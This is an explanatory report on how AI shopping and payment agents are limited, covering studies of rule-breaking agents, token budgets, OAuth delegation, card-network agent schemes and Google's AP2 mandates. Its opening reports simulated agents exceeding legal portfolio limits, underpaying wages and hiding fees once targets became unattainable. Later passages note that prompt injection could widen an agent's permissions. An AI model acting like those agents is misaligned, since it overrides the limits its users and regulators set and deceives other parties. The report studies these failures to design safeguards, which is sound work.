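An agent may also break a rule because doing so helps it reach its goal. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models in simulated economic roles, including portfolio manager, employer and online platform. Across 828 cases, the models broke legal limits, hid information, discriminated or misused private data in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. In one example, a platform agent advertises a meal deal without mentioning the service fee, which would make it harder for a buyer's agent to stay within a budget.

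Violation rates ranged from 10.1% to 29.5% even when nobody asked for a violation. The difference between requested and unrequested violations was greatest for a limit on how much of a portfolio could go into one asset. All eight models refused when a user asked them to exceed this limit, but two of them exceeded it in 92% and 94% of cases when they simply had a target for returns. A test made up only of improper requests would have missed these violations.

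The researchers then ran agents for 30 rounds and raised their targets every ten rounds. In the portfolio task, no model broke the limit in the first ten rounds. Once the target was higher than permitted trades could achieve, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. It stayed at zero in matched runs with a constant target. GPT-5.4 broke a rule in 0.3% of the one-off portfolio cases, but in 100% of its decisions after the target became unattainable within the rules. In a similar test with a minimum wage, GPT-5.4 and two other models never paid less than the legal minimum, while the other five paid less when the cost target required it.

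A shopper can create the same conflict by asking for a refundable flight under $200 when none exists. The agent should report that it can't find one, but it may drop a condition to complete the task. Nobody has shown that shopping agents do this as often as the simulated portfolio managers did. Still, it would be sensible to test shopping agents with impossible requests.

Most of these results came from simple numerical checks, but Claude Opus 4.6 judged some cases of omission, understatement and misuse of personal data. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.1% of a sample of 92 decisions. On misleading understatement, agreement was only 77.1%, and the judge tended to miss violations, so the true rate of deception may be higher than reported.

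### Telling an agent its budget or enforcing it

Operators often tell an agent its budget and also enforce it, so it is unclear which of the two changes the agent's behaviour. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) separated the two in an experiment with agents that repair computer programs. The budget was in tokens, meaning the small pieces of text by which providers measure and bill model use, not payment credentials.

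In the main test, an open model, qwen3-coder-30B, attempted 136 repairs four times under each of five conditions. The budget was 1,532 tokens. As a placebo, one group received a sentence of similar length unrelated to the budget.

| Condition | Repairs solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Budget enforced but not stated | 53.5% | 630 |
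| Budget enforced, with placebo sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget stated and enforced | 57.9% | 609 |

Stating the budget without enforcing it reduced average use by only about 8%, and the agents still used six times the stated amount. Enforcing it cut use by 94% but also lowered the share of repairs solved by 20 percentage points.

In the last three rows, telling the agent about an enforced budget had no detectable benefit beyond that of the placebo, an unrelated sentence. Success was 53.5% with silent enforcement and 57.9% with the budget stated, but the placebo raised it at least as much. The difference between the stated budget and the placebo was −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7).

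This is the most direct comparison of an instruction with an external limit, but it differs from shopping because an agent can't easily count its own tokens, whereas a shop shows it the price. Nabi and colleagues also gave the agent a running count of its remaining tokens, which made no difference to success. They did this with the cap in force, so a running count might still help an agent keep to a budget that isn't enforced. A larger model might also pay more attention to the stated amount.

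Reports from deployed systems suggest that agents can overspend when no working cap exists. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases in which agents ran up unexpected costs, from public reports about 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. One common cause was an agent that kept retrying a failed step. The charges were for using models, not for purchases, and most of the cases are better evidence of missing or faulty limits than of agents ignoring a stated budget.

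Khan searched for reports of failures, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur but not how common they are. External limits can also fail when several agents draw on one budget at once, as they did in 11 entries. When Khan reproduced this with a counter that didn't coordinate their spending, the agents exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. A counter that handled one request at a time prevented every overrun.

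### Are instructions enough for the strongest models?

The best evidence that agents might keep to their rules comes from Agent Money Benchmark. Five of its 12 models made no payment or budget errors in a combined 400 runs, even though many tasks included dishonest sellers. Most of the other experiments used older or smaller models, and violations have fallen as models have improved. In the airline test, for example, the rate fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. Today's best models would probably break the same rules less often than the models in those experiments did.

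However, 80 tasks per model are too few to establish a very low error rate. A model with a true error rate of 3.5% would still have about a 6% chance of completing all 80 without an error, and even a much lower rate matters when an agent makes thousands of purchases. Combining the results of the five models only adds more runs of the same 80 tasks. A near-perfect score also may not hold in a different situation, as GPT-5.4's change from 0.3% to 100% in the portfolio simulation suggests.

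Users won't always choose the most reliable model. GPT-6 Luna cost $0.07 per payment task, compared with $0.26 for GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheapest model without a payment or budget error. The extra 19 cents is trivial when buying a $200 flight, but it far exceeds the price of data sold for a tenth of a cent. A merchant or bank may not know which model the user chose.

With one of the best models, instructions may therefore be enough for purchases where the user can accept an occasional mistake. They are a poor basis for limits that must hold every time, or that another party has to rely on without knowing the model. Chen and colleagues recommend basing each model's spending authority on its measured performance, and checking receipts and prices before every payment.

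## Specifications: how online services recognise an agent acting for a user

An airline can hold an agent to a user's limits only if it knows that an agent is acting, for whom, and what that person allowed. A password identifies only the account. Several technical standards can give the airline more of this information, but a standard shows only what a service could check, not how many airlines have adopted it.

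### How OAuth gives a program access to an account

OAuth is the common standard for letting one program use an account at another company without learning the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Suppose the airline also accepts bookings this way, and a user asks an agent for the refundable flight under $200:

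1. The agent opens the airline's login page in the user's browser. It sends its own identifier and the scopes it wants, such as "search flights" and "make bookings". A scope is a named category of permission.
2. The user logs in on the airline's page, so the agent never sees the password. The page names the agent and lists the scopes, and the user consents or refuses.
3. The airline returns a one-time code through the browser.
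4. The agent exchanges the code for an access token. It must also supply a secret whose hash it sent in step 1, which stops anyone who intercepts the code from using it.
5. The agent sends the access token with its booking request. The airline checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that its scope covers bookings.
6. The access token expires, often within about an hour. The agent may also hold a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token while the user is away.
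7. The user can revoke the permission in the airline's account settings, after which the airline issues no more tokens to the agent.

These steps don't include the $200 limit, and a "make bookings" scope covers a ticket at any price. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program request more specific permission. An airline that supported it could ask the user to approve "one booking, up to $200, refundable for 24 hours" and then enforce all three conditions. The airline could check the refund condition because, unlike the card issuer, it knows the fare rules.

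Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), people often leave tokens and permanent access keys unprotected in settings files and logs. An extension called DPoP reduces this risk by requiring the program to sign each request with a private key, so a thief needs both the token and the key.

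### Impersonation and delegation

If the agent uses the user's login, the airline cannot tell that an agent is acting. This is impersonation, and NIST describes giving agents personal passwords as a common pattern. The same thing happens when an agent works in a browser where the user has already logged in.

The alternative is delegation, in which the airline sees both parties. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard built on OAuth. Its October 2025 report, South (2025), *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, recommends tokens that carry two identities: one field names the user who gave permission and another names the agent using it. For the flight, the difference is:

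| | Agent uses the user's login | Token names the user and the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the airline can log | The user booked a flight | This agent booked a flight for this user |
| What it can limit | Whatever it limits for the whole account | This agent's actions, such as one booking up to $200 |
| What it can revoke | The user's password or login session, which may also lock out the user | This agent's access, leaving the user's login alone |

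Ordinary OAuth falls between the two columns. The airline knows which program it issued the token to, but the program's identifier may reveal little about who is responsible for it. South points to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a popular way to connect AI models to tools, which has let programs register themselves automatically. This makes connecting easy but creates clients with no link to an accountable developer. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that developers who apply OAuth to agents unchanged tend to end up with an agent that replays the user's token or holds a broad, permanent key.

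Delegation works only if the user chooses it over sharing a password. NIST considers delegation harder for consumer agents than for a company's own agents, because the business receiving the request has little control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a person. It expects users to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of developing credentials that tie an agent to its user.

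### Credentials that state the agent's limits

South and colleagues propose adding two tokens to OpenID Connect, whose existing ID token identifies the user. One of these, an agent-ID token, would identify the agent and could describe what it is unable to do. In their medical example, a text-only agent makes a diagnosis without watching a video in the patient's file, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the agent's credential had stated that it couldn't process video, the patient portal could have asked for a human review.

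The second new token, the delegation token, would state what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The user would sign it, and it would contain hashes of the other two tokens to tie the permission to one user and one agent. An airline would check the signature and the hashes, then compare the order with the stated limits.

Someone still has to turn "refundable and under $200" into rules that software can enforce. South and colleagues propose that a language model draft the rules and the user approve them. They recommend restricting which resources an agent can use, such as websites, files and accounts, because software can list these more easily than it can describe an open-ended task. They left tests of the model's drafting to future work and acknowledge that users may miss errors and that prompt injection could widen the permissions. If the model turned "refundable" into "changeable"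 and the user didn't notice, the airline would enforce the wrong rule.

The design also poses a privacy risk, because a company that vouches for the user's identity, such as Google, could track which services the agent visits. Verifiable credentials, signed statements that the agent itself carries and presents, reduce this tracking, but OpenID Connect has better-tested software for renewing and revoking permission.

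The OpenID Foundation report focuses more on making existing standards work together. It finds that OAuth already works well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present, but less well when the agent works across organisations or runs unattended for days. Microsoft and Okta have begun to offer their own identity systems for agents, and South warns that incompatible systems would force developers to build a separate connection for each. Nagabhushanaradhya's *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) is one candidate for a common format. It defines standard fields for an agent's identity and the chain of people and agents that authorised it.

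An agent may also reach a shop where its user has no account. For this case, the report describes KYAPay, a protocol that puts verified identity and payment details in one token so the agent can register and pay in a single step.

### When one agent hands work to another

A travel program might pass the flight search to one specialised agent and the hotel search to another. Each agent should receive less authority than the travel program had, and the airline should be able to trace the flight agent's permission back to the user.

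South describes two ways to narrow authority along the chain. With OAuth Token Exchange, the first agent requests a more restricted token from a central server and passes it on. The server keeps control and can revoke access easily, but each request adds a delay. With token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent adds the restriction itself without contacting anyone. This is faster, but the original issuer may have no record of the new token.

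Narrower tokens don't cap total spending, so two agents with a $200 token each could spend $400. Tracing permission through a chain of agents from different companies is a harder problem. According to *AI Identity*, as of April 2026 no production-ready standard let every service along such a chain verify the permission back to the person who started the chain.

### Asking for too much, or too often

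It is hard to give an agent only the permissions it needs, because nobody knows in advance which steps it will take. A user can grant broad permission at the start or approve each step, but both have problems. The OpenID Foundation report gives the example of an agent told to move an advertising budget to wherever it gets the most clicks. The task could take hundreds of separate actions within seconds, far more than anyone could review.

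People who see too many approval requests start accepting them without reading them. NIST compares this consent fatigue to an attack in which a thief with a stolen password triggers login prompts until the victim accepts one. It also warns that an agent that can ask its user questions might ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user.

South recommends setting limits in advance and asking the user only about unusual or risky actions. Using an existing OpenID standard, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a service can send such a request to the user's phone while the agent continues with other work. In the flight example, the user could get no prompt for a fare that meets the conditions and one prompt for a $210 fare. Someone still has to decide which actions count as unusual, and a wrong decision either gives the user too many prompts again or lets a bad purchase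 through.

### Revoking permission while a task is running

Suppose the agent receives an access token at 10:00 that is valid until 11:00, and the user revokes permission at 10:15. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so the agent might still be able to book at 10:45. The airline could avoid this by checking the token's status with the issuer before every action, but this would add some delay, and bookings would fail whenever the issuer was offline. *Provable Authority*, a proposal by the identity company ChainIT, would allow a recently saved status for low-risk payments and require a live check for high-risk ones.

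The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework instead has the issuer notify other services soon after a user revokes access. This works less well for chains of agents, because there is no clear way to extend the revocation to tokens that agents have narrowed in scope and passed on by themselves.

South therefore also suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. Revoking a credential doesn't cancel a ticket the agent has already bought, but if the credential allows only one booking, a late revocation leaves the user with at most one unwanted ticket.

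### Signing web requests

OAuth helps only when an agent uses an interface that accepts tokens. Many agents instead click through the same web pages that people use. South and colleagues suggest that websites direct agents to an interface where they can present credentials. Websites would do this through robots.txt, a file that states where automated visitors may go, but agents can ignore it.

Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would let agents identify themselves on ordinary web pages. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a standard for signing parts of a web request. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls. The agent's software signs each request with the matching secret key, and the signature covers details such as the website's domain, the current time and an expiry time.

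The website fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches the request, is for the right domain and has not expired. A signature copied from a request to one airline therefore fails at another. A valid signature is much stronger evidence of the agent's identity than the browser name sent with a request, which any program can fake. The check also still works when the agent's network address changes.

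A valid signature identifies the company or platform that runs the agent. If 10,000 people use the same service, all their agents may sign with the same key, so an airline can't tell from the signature which user sent a request or whether that user set a $200 limit. An agent misled by planted text also signs its requests correctly. The airline would need both the signature to recognise the operator and a delegated token to learn what the user allowed. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on these signatures for card purchases.

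Websites can still refuse an agent they have identified. South also raises the possibility of a two-tier web, in which identified agents get access and anonymous ones face restrictions.

### The state of the standards

The parts that an airline would need are at different stages:

| What the airline needs | Specification | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access without the user's password | OAuth 2.0 | Published and widely used; version 2.1 was still a draft in February 2026 |
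| Detailed limits on a permission | Rich Authorization Requests | Published |
| One token naming user and agent | OAuth Token Exchange | Published; a separate OAuth method for AI agents was a draft in October 2025 |
| Recognition of agents that browse | Web Bot Auth | IETF proposal in October 2025, based on a published signature standard |

NIST is working out how organisations should combine such standards. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues), proposed building a demonstration with commercial products and publishing a practical guide. Its questions included how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie that action to a person's approval. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

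Companies had also answered a separate NIST request about securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises calls from Okta, Cloudflare and others for unique agent credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity or security products. Filers broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

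In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. They cover how federal agencies and cloud providers issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026). The agent project is less advanced. In mid-November, NCCoE, the NIST centre running it, still described it as a potential project and invited comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

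The concept paper focuses on agents inside a company that controls both the agent and the systems it uses. The initial work excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which for an airline will often include a customer's shopping agent. Booth and colleagues say later stages could cover agents that individuals use.

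## Specifications: how card networks recognise and limit an agent

NIST has left customers' shopping agents for a possible later stage, but the card networks already have schemes for them. Visa and Mastercard register agents, issue them substitute card numbers and let users set spending limits. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol instead has the merchant's payment company issue a token for a single checkout. All these systems can limit how much an agent pays, but they are less suited to conditions such as "refundable within 24 hours".

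### From enrolment to payment

Visa's programme for agent payments is Intelligent Commerce. Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), from a payment company that Visa owns, sets out the sequence for businesses that run an agent on their own website. For the flight, it would go like this:

1. The user enters a card. Cybersource replaces the number with a token, which stays inactive until the user verifies their identity.
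2. The user asks for a refundable return flight for at most $200 and verifies the request.
3. The agent sends the request to Cybersource, which returns an ID for it.
4. The agent shows the flights that fit best, and the user chooses one and a card.
5. The agent asks Cybersource for the payment credentials, giving the request's ID, the airline and the price.
6. The agent pays through the ordinary payment system, and the issuer approves or declines.
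7. The agent reports the result to Cybersource.

Users verify themselves with a passkey, a secret key on their phone or computer that they typically unlock with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. When the user sets this up, the issuer can accept the link between the card and the device, or challenge it with a one-time code or a request in the banking app. Later purchases on the same device don't need this check again, so the issuer vets the user and device before anyone knows what the agent will buy.

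Enrolment can also tie the card to a particular agent. *VIC Enroll Card*, the payment company Juspay's instructions for joining Visa's programme, includes the agent's own merchant ID in the request. In Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, the developer registers the agent, then links a card to it and sets spending rules for a specific purchase. The user approves the purchase with a passkey before the agent gets the credentials, and can later remove the card from the application.

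### Where the $200 limit goes

In step 3, Cybersource requires a maximum amount, an expiry time and a written description of the purchase. The preferred merchant, the quantity and the user's original words are optional.

One of the guide's sample requests is for a morning flight from Austin to Chicago on 14 September, with a carry-on, a checked bag and a spending limit of $350. Only the spending limit has a required field that a program can easily compare with the order. The morning departure and the checked bag would go into the description, where a person or a language model would have to interpret them.

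When the agent requests the credentials in step 5, it must give the merchant's name, web address and country, and the total price. It can also give the fare's refund and cancellation policies.

Cybersource now has both the $200 limit and the $190 price. The guide says that recording the request lets Cybersource verify that the agent is following the customer's intent, but doesn't specify which system compares the amounts, or when. Because the agent supplies the price in step 5, a check at that point would miss a later, larger charge, whereas a check during payment authorisation would use the amount the merchant submitted.

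According to the documentation for Cybersource's code library, a request for credentials either returns them in a signed package or remains pending until the cardholder verifies again. If the user changes the limit, the agent has to send an update, which can also require new verification.

### How a shop recognises a registered agent

The agent also has to get past the airline's defences against bots. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses this with signed web requests, like those in Web Bot Auth, and adds Visa's approval of the agent. Visa vets an agent before adding it to a registry, which Finextra's *The Role of Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol in Agentic Commerce* compares to a guest list.

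Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* assigns the signature check to the merchant, which can delegate it to a content delivery network, a company that serves the merchant's web pages. Whichever company does the check verifies the signature using Visa's registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

The protocol covers three kinds of information:

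- **Agent intent:** an approved agent wants to buy a specific product or get more details about it, as Visa described it at the launch.
- **Consumer recognition:** data that links the agent to a customer, such as the user's frequent-flyer number.
- **Payment information:** data that supports the payment itself.

These let the airline distinguish an approved agent from an unknown bot and may let it recognise the customer. But approval applies to the agent in general, so a valid signature is not evidence that the agent read this fare's refund rules correctly.

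Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Fourez (2025), explains that the company registers and verifies each agent before it can pay on the network. The agent then uses an agentic token, a changing credential that identifies the transaction as an agent's and makes it traceable. Fourez adds that these tokens allow programmable controls on individual transactions.

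Agent Pay has a simple version that merchants can use without writing new code. The merchant's content delivery network recognises the agent using Web Bot Auth, and the agent then fills in the ordinary card form with a code that fits the existing fields. Merchants that integrate more closely can also receive the user's intent, including the cart contents, spending limits and how long the permission lasts.

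The difference affects who can enforce the user's limits. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* divides its tests for merchants into three levels. At the first, the merchant tests whether agents can find products, interpret the returns policy and check out. The second adds tests of the agent's signature and the payment credential. Only the third tests whether the merchant's system rejects purchases outside the user's limits. A merchant can therefore accept agents' payments before it can check what their users allowed.

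### A token for one checkout

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the user saves a card in ChatGPT. When the user buys something, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider with an "allowance", a set of limits on their use. The provider returns a token, OpenAI forwards it to the merchant, and the merchant processes the payment as it would any other. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its provider remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks.

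Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires six fields in the allowance. For the $190 flight, they would be:

| Field | Value for the flight |
|---|---|
| Reason | One-time use, the only option |
| Maximum amount | 19000, in cents |
| Currency | US dollars |
| Merchant | This airline |
| Checkout session | This order |
| Expiry | For example, 6 p.m. today |

Like any scoped token, this one is of little use to a thief. It also stops the airline from charging $230 for a $190 ticket.

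The shared payment token is a weaker limit on the agent. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the agent sets the token's maximum to match the transaction total. If the agent builds a $240 order, the token allows $240, even if the user set a $200 budget. OpenAI describes the purchase as user-approved, so in this design the $200 limit depends on the user noticing the price before approving it.

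Stripe's token also gives the seller information about the buyer. *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* lists the business profile of the agent that issued the token, the card's brand and last four digits, the limits and the amount already charged. The token has no dedicated field for the user's request, but it has space for other data. In Stripe's example, the token has a $10 limit and lasts 24 hours. The agent can revoke a token earlier if the seller hasn't used it.

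The seller may also receive risk scores. Stripe estimates how likely it is that the card is stolen, that someone is testing stolen card numbers, that the payment will lead to a fraudulent dispute, that the issuer will decline it, and that a bot is using the credential. These scores can help stop a thief, but none estimates whether an honest user's agent has picked the wrong fare.

### What reaches the issuer

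Agent payments run on systems that banks and merchants already use. PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* describes Agent Pay as a way for agents to transact within established card payment systems. Using existing systems makes adoption easier, but an ordinary authorisation request was not designed to carry a shopper's instructions.

How much the issuer learns about the agent depends on the payment route. Mastercard promises issuers enough information to recognise purchases that agents complete through Agent Pay. In Adyen's version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant labels the payment as an unscheduled charge to a saved card. Merchants also use this label for charges unrelated to AI, so it doesn't identify an agent on its own. OpenAI prefers to send a token from the card network but also accepts the full card number, in which case the network's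 token controls don't apply.

The issuer may also be unable to check with the cardholder. Worldpay's *ACP delegate token* restricts the protocol to guest card payments and does not offer 3-D Secure, so an issuer with doubts about such a payment would have to approve or decline it without that check.

For the flight, the information is divided roughly as follows:

| Party | Price and airline | Whether an agent is buying | User's $200 limit | Fare's refund terms |
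|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Yes | If the agent identifies itself | Only with a closer connection | Yes |
| Cybersource, in Visa's programme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent includes them |
| Airline's payment provider, in OpenAI's protocol | Yes | Yes | No, only the order total | No required field |
| Issuer, in an ordinary authorisation request | Yes | Depends on the route | No | Normally no |

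The airline knows the refund terms but may not know that the user wanted a refundable fare. Cybersource may have that request in the written description, but it depends on the agent for the terms. The issuer, which approves the payment, typically has neither the request nor the terms.

*Agentic Payments Are About to Break the Meaning of an Authorized Transaction* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Troy Mann of FIS, which supplies technology to banks, thinks the next questions are who gave the machine permission to spend and whether the bank can prove it.

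### A $190 ticket that passes every amount check

Suppose the agent finds a $190 fare that the traveller can cancel for a credit but not a refund. It mistakes this for a refundable fare and tells the user the flight meets both conditions. The user trusts the agent and approves.

Every automatic check can then succeed:

- The airline finds a valid signature from a registered agent.
- The price is below the $200 maximum in Visa's programme, and the permission hasn't expired.
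- If the purchase goes through OpenAI's protocol instead, the charge matches the token's $190 maximum, the merchant and the checkout session.
- The issuer finds enough credit and no sign of fraud, so it approves the payment.

The user still has a ticket they did not authorise. A lower maximum would not help, because a refundable ticket might cost the same $190. A list of permitted merchants would not help either if the airline sells both fares.

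Making the refund policy a required field would help, but an agent that misread the policy could copy its mistake into the field, and a program would still have to compare two pieces of free text. A signed refund date from the airline would avoid both problems, but only if the user's condition also had its own field.

Signed records of the user's permission could carry such conditions to the other parties. Mastercard plans to build its own version of these records, Verifiable Intent, into Agent Pay, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent*.

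### Specifications, pilots and live products

These systems are at different stages. Visa published sample code for the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 (Ecosyste.ms, *trusted-agent-protocol*, 2025). Cybersource released its Intelligent Commerce guide as a pilot in September 2025, and still warned in the December revision that the passkey service might contain bugs or unfinished work. In September 2026, Visa described Intelligent Commerce as still being deployed, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026).

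Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay in April 2025. Mastercard later said it planned to start with Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders and include all its US cardholders by that year's holiday season. This target only covers eligibility, so it doesn't show how many purchases agents make or how often a limit stops one.

OpenAI has published the payment token's specification, which is also on the protocol's website. Stripe built the first compatible version, which it labels a "private preview" in its documentation. Adyen and Worldpay have written instructions for their own versions.

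On 17 September 2026, Mastercard introduced a virtual card that lets an agent buy online without asking the user each time, Sataua reports. Cardholders can cap the spending, restrict the card to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. The spending cap and retailer restriction are external limits that a program can check. Only the approval requirement could catch the non-refundable ticket, provided the user sees and reads the fare rules.

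Businesses have a similar option in Agent Pay for Machines. Mastercard describes it as a system in which organisations set spending limits and software enforces them, for payment methods ranging from cards to stablecoins. Mastercard (2026) also announced Agent Connect for merchants, who have to decide which agents can access their products.

According to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026), Visa and Mastercard both released tools for managing the risks of AI agents that month and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. The name comes from the know-your-customer checks that banks run on account holders. A shared protocol could spare developers from proving an agent's identity separately to each network. Verifying an agent's identity would not make it better at tasks such as reading fare rules.

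### Should the networks decide which agents can pay?

The networks argue that merchants and banks need a common way to recognise legitimate agents. Visa's *From bot to buyer* points out that agents' transactions often match the patterns that older fraud systems block. An agent that compares dozens of fares and checks out in seconds may look like an attack even when its user has approved everything. If each airline and bank had to investigate every agent itself, many would probably block all agents.

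Card networks are well placed to recognise and limit agents because they already connect issuers with merchants. A single registration can make an agent recognisable to many merchants, and Mastercard's simple version requires little work from them. The network also handles every payment made with its tokens, so it can enforce a limit across different merchants. It can't control payments the agent makes with another network's card or a stablecoin wallet.

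Critics object that this gives the networks power over which agents can trade. Phil Bruno of the payments company ACI Worldwide told Sataua, "This is a land grab for infrastructure standards." He argued that networks that set the standards could keep the commerce in their own systems for decades. ACI has its own interests in how the payments market develops, but PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) also describes Visa and Mastercard as competing to own the rules for authentication and authorisation, as well as for transaction volume.

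Registration is the main source of this power. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes Mastercard's product documentation as stating that "only registered agents can transact" through Agent Pay. A large AI company can probably manage the vetting, but it could be harder for a small developer or for someone running an open-source agent on a home computer without a company behind them. The networks also earn money from card payments, so they have little reason to favour an agent that looks for cheaper ways to pay.

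For now, an unregistered agent can still pay by typing an ordinary card number into a checkout form, if the merchant and issuer allow it, or by using a payment provider that supports OpenAI's protocol. The signature methods are based on open standards, so a merchant could also recognise agents that neither network has approved.

These options would become more limited if merchants and issuers began to refuse agents for not being in a registry. Fourez presents blocking untrusted traffic as a benefit of Mastercard's framework, and JPMorgan Chase already blocks purchases by agents that have been given its customers' card numbers. The shared know-your-agent work could make exclusion more serious, depending on its design. A developer that Mastercard turns down today can still apply to Visa, but if both networks relied on one decision, a mistaken rejection could shut the agent out of both. Published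 admission criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk without weakening the checks on an agent's identity.

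## Signed purchase mandates: how they work and how they fail in tests

Google's AP2 uses mandates, which are signed records of the user's permission. It specifies which mandates an agent needs, who signs them and who checks them before a purchase goes through. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains that version 0.1 focused mainly on purchases the user approves on the spot. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is away and defences against reused mandates. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance are continuing to standardise AP2.

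### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the product, assembles the order and drafts the mandates.
- The **merchant** signs the order and checks that the agent may buy these items.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases a payment token.
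- The **merchant's payment processor** checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.
- The **trusted surface** shows the mandates to the user and obtains consent.

One company can play several roles. For example, an agent's provider could run the trusted surface inside its own app. But the trusted surface can't use a language model, and every check has to run in ordinary code. AP2's designers consider prompt injection infeasible to prevent, so they treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker.

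The Checkout Mandate goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The Payment Mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network, and covers the amount, the payee and the card. Each has an open form, which sets limits before anyone has chosen a purchase, and a closed form, which approves one specific purchase.

The merchant's signed checkout ties the two closed mandates together. For the $190 flight, the airline signs a file listing the flight and its price, and a hash of that file goes into both mandates. The purchase fails if someone changes the price or attaches the Payment Mandate to a different order.

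Splitting the mandates also protects the user's privacy. The airline doesn't need to see the $200 limit, and an airline that knew it would have less reason to offer $190. An airline that processes its own payments would see the limit anyway. If the user allows three airlines, the agent can show each one only its own name.

### Booking while the user is present

1. The agent finds a $190 fare and assembles the order. The airline signs the checkout.
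2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards the user has saved and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both closed mandates, including the hash of the checkout, and passes them to the trusted surface.
4. The trusted surface shows the contents. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token for this purchase.
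6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline, which compares the order with the one it signed.
7. The payment processor checks the token and takes the payment. The airline and the processor return signed receipts.

These mandates don't have to include the $200 limit, because the user approves a specific $190 ticket. If the fare is too high or the refund terms are missing, the user has to notice in step 4.

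### Booking while the user is away

Suppose the user wants the agent to wait until the fare falls below $200:

1. The agent restates the request and drafts open mandates with the acceptable flights, the permitted airlines and the $200 maximum.
2. The user approves them on the trusted surface. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief can't use them without the agent's secret key.
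3. The user leaves. At three in the morning the fare drops to $190, and the airline signs a checkout.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for this order and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates and compares the payment with the user's limits before releasing a token.
6. The airline receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates and compares the order with the limits. The processor then takes the payment.

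AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task. A sample open mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. A user willing to wait three weeks for a cheaper fare needs a mandate that lasts much longer, which gives an attacker more time to misuse it.

### What each party checks

Three parties verify the mandates, and the card network does too if it takes part:

- **The airline** checks the signatures and confirms that the hash matches its latest signed checkout. If the user is away, it also checks the order against every limit in the open Checkout Mandate.
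- **The credential provider**, and the network where it is involved, checks the signatures on the Payment Mandate. If the user is away, it checks the payment against the limits in the open Payment Mandate.
- **The payment processor** checks that the token is valid only for this checkout, typically by inspecting a Payment Mandate inside the token.

The issuer, which is not one of the five roles, approves or declines the charge as usual. Sharing the Payment Mandate with it is optional.

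These parties can enforce only limits that have a defined format. For a flight, the formats in version 0.2 cover the following:

| User's condition | Matching limit in version 0.2 | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| At most $200 | Amount range | Credential provider |
| Only these airlines | Allowed merchants and allowed payees | Airline and credential provider |
| One of these flights | List of acceptable item IDs | Airline |
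| Pay before 30 June | Execution date | Credential provider |
| No more than $1,000 over several trips | Budget, combined with permission to reuse the mandate | Credential provider |
| Refundable within 24 hours | None | Nobody |

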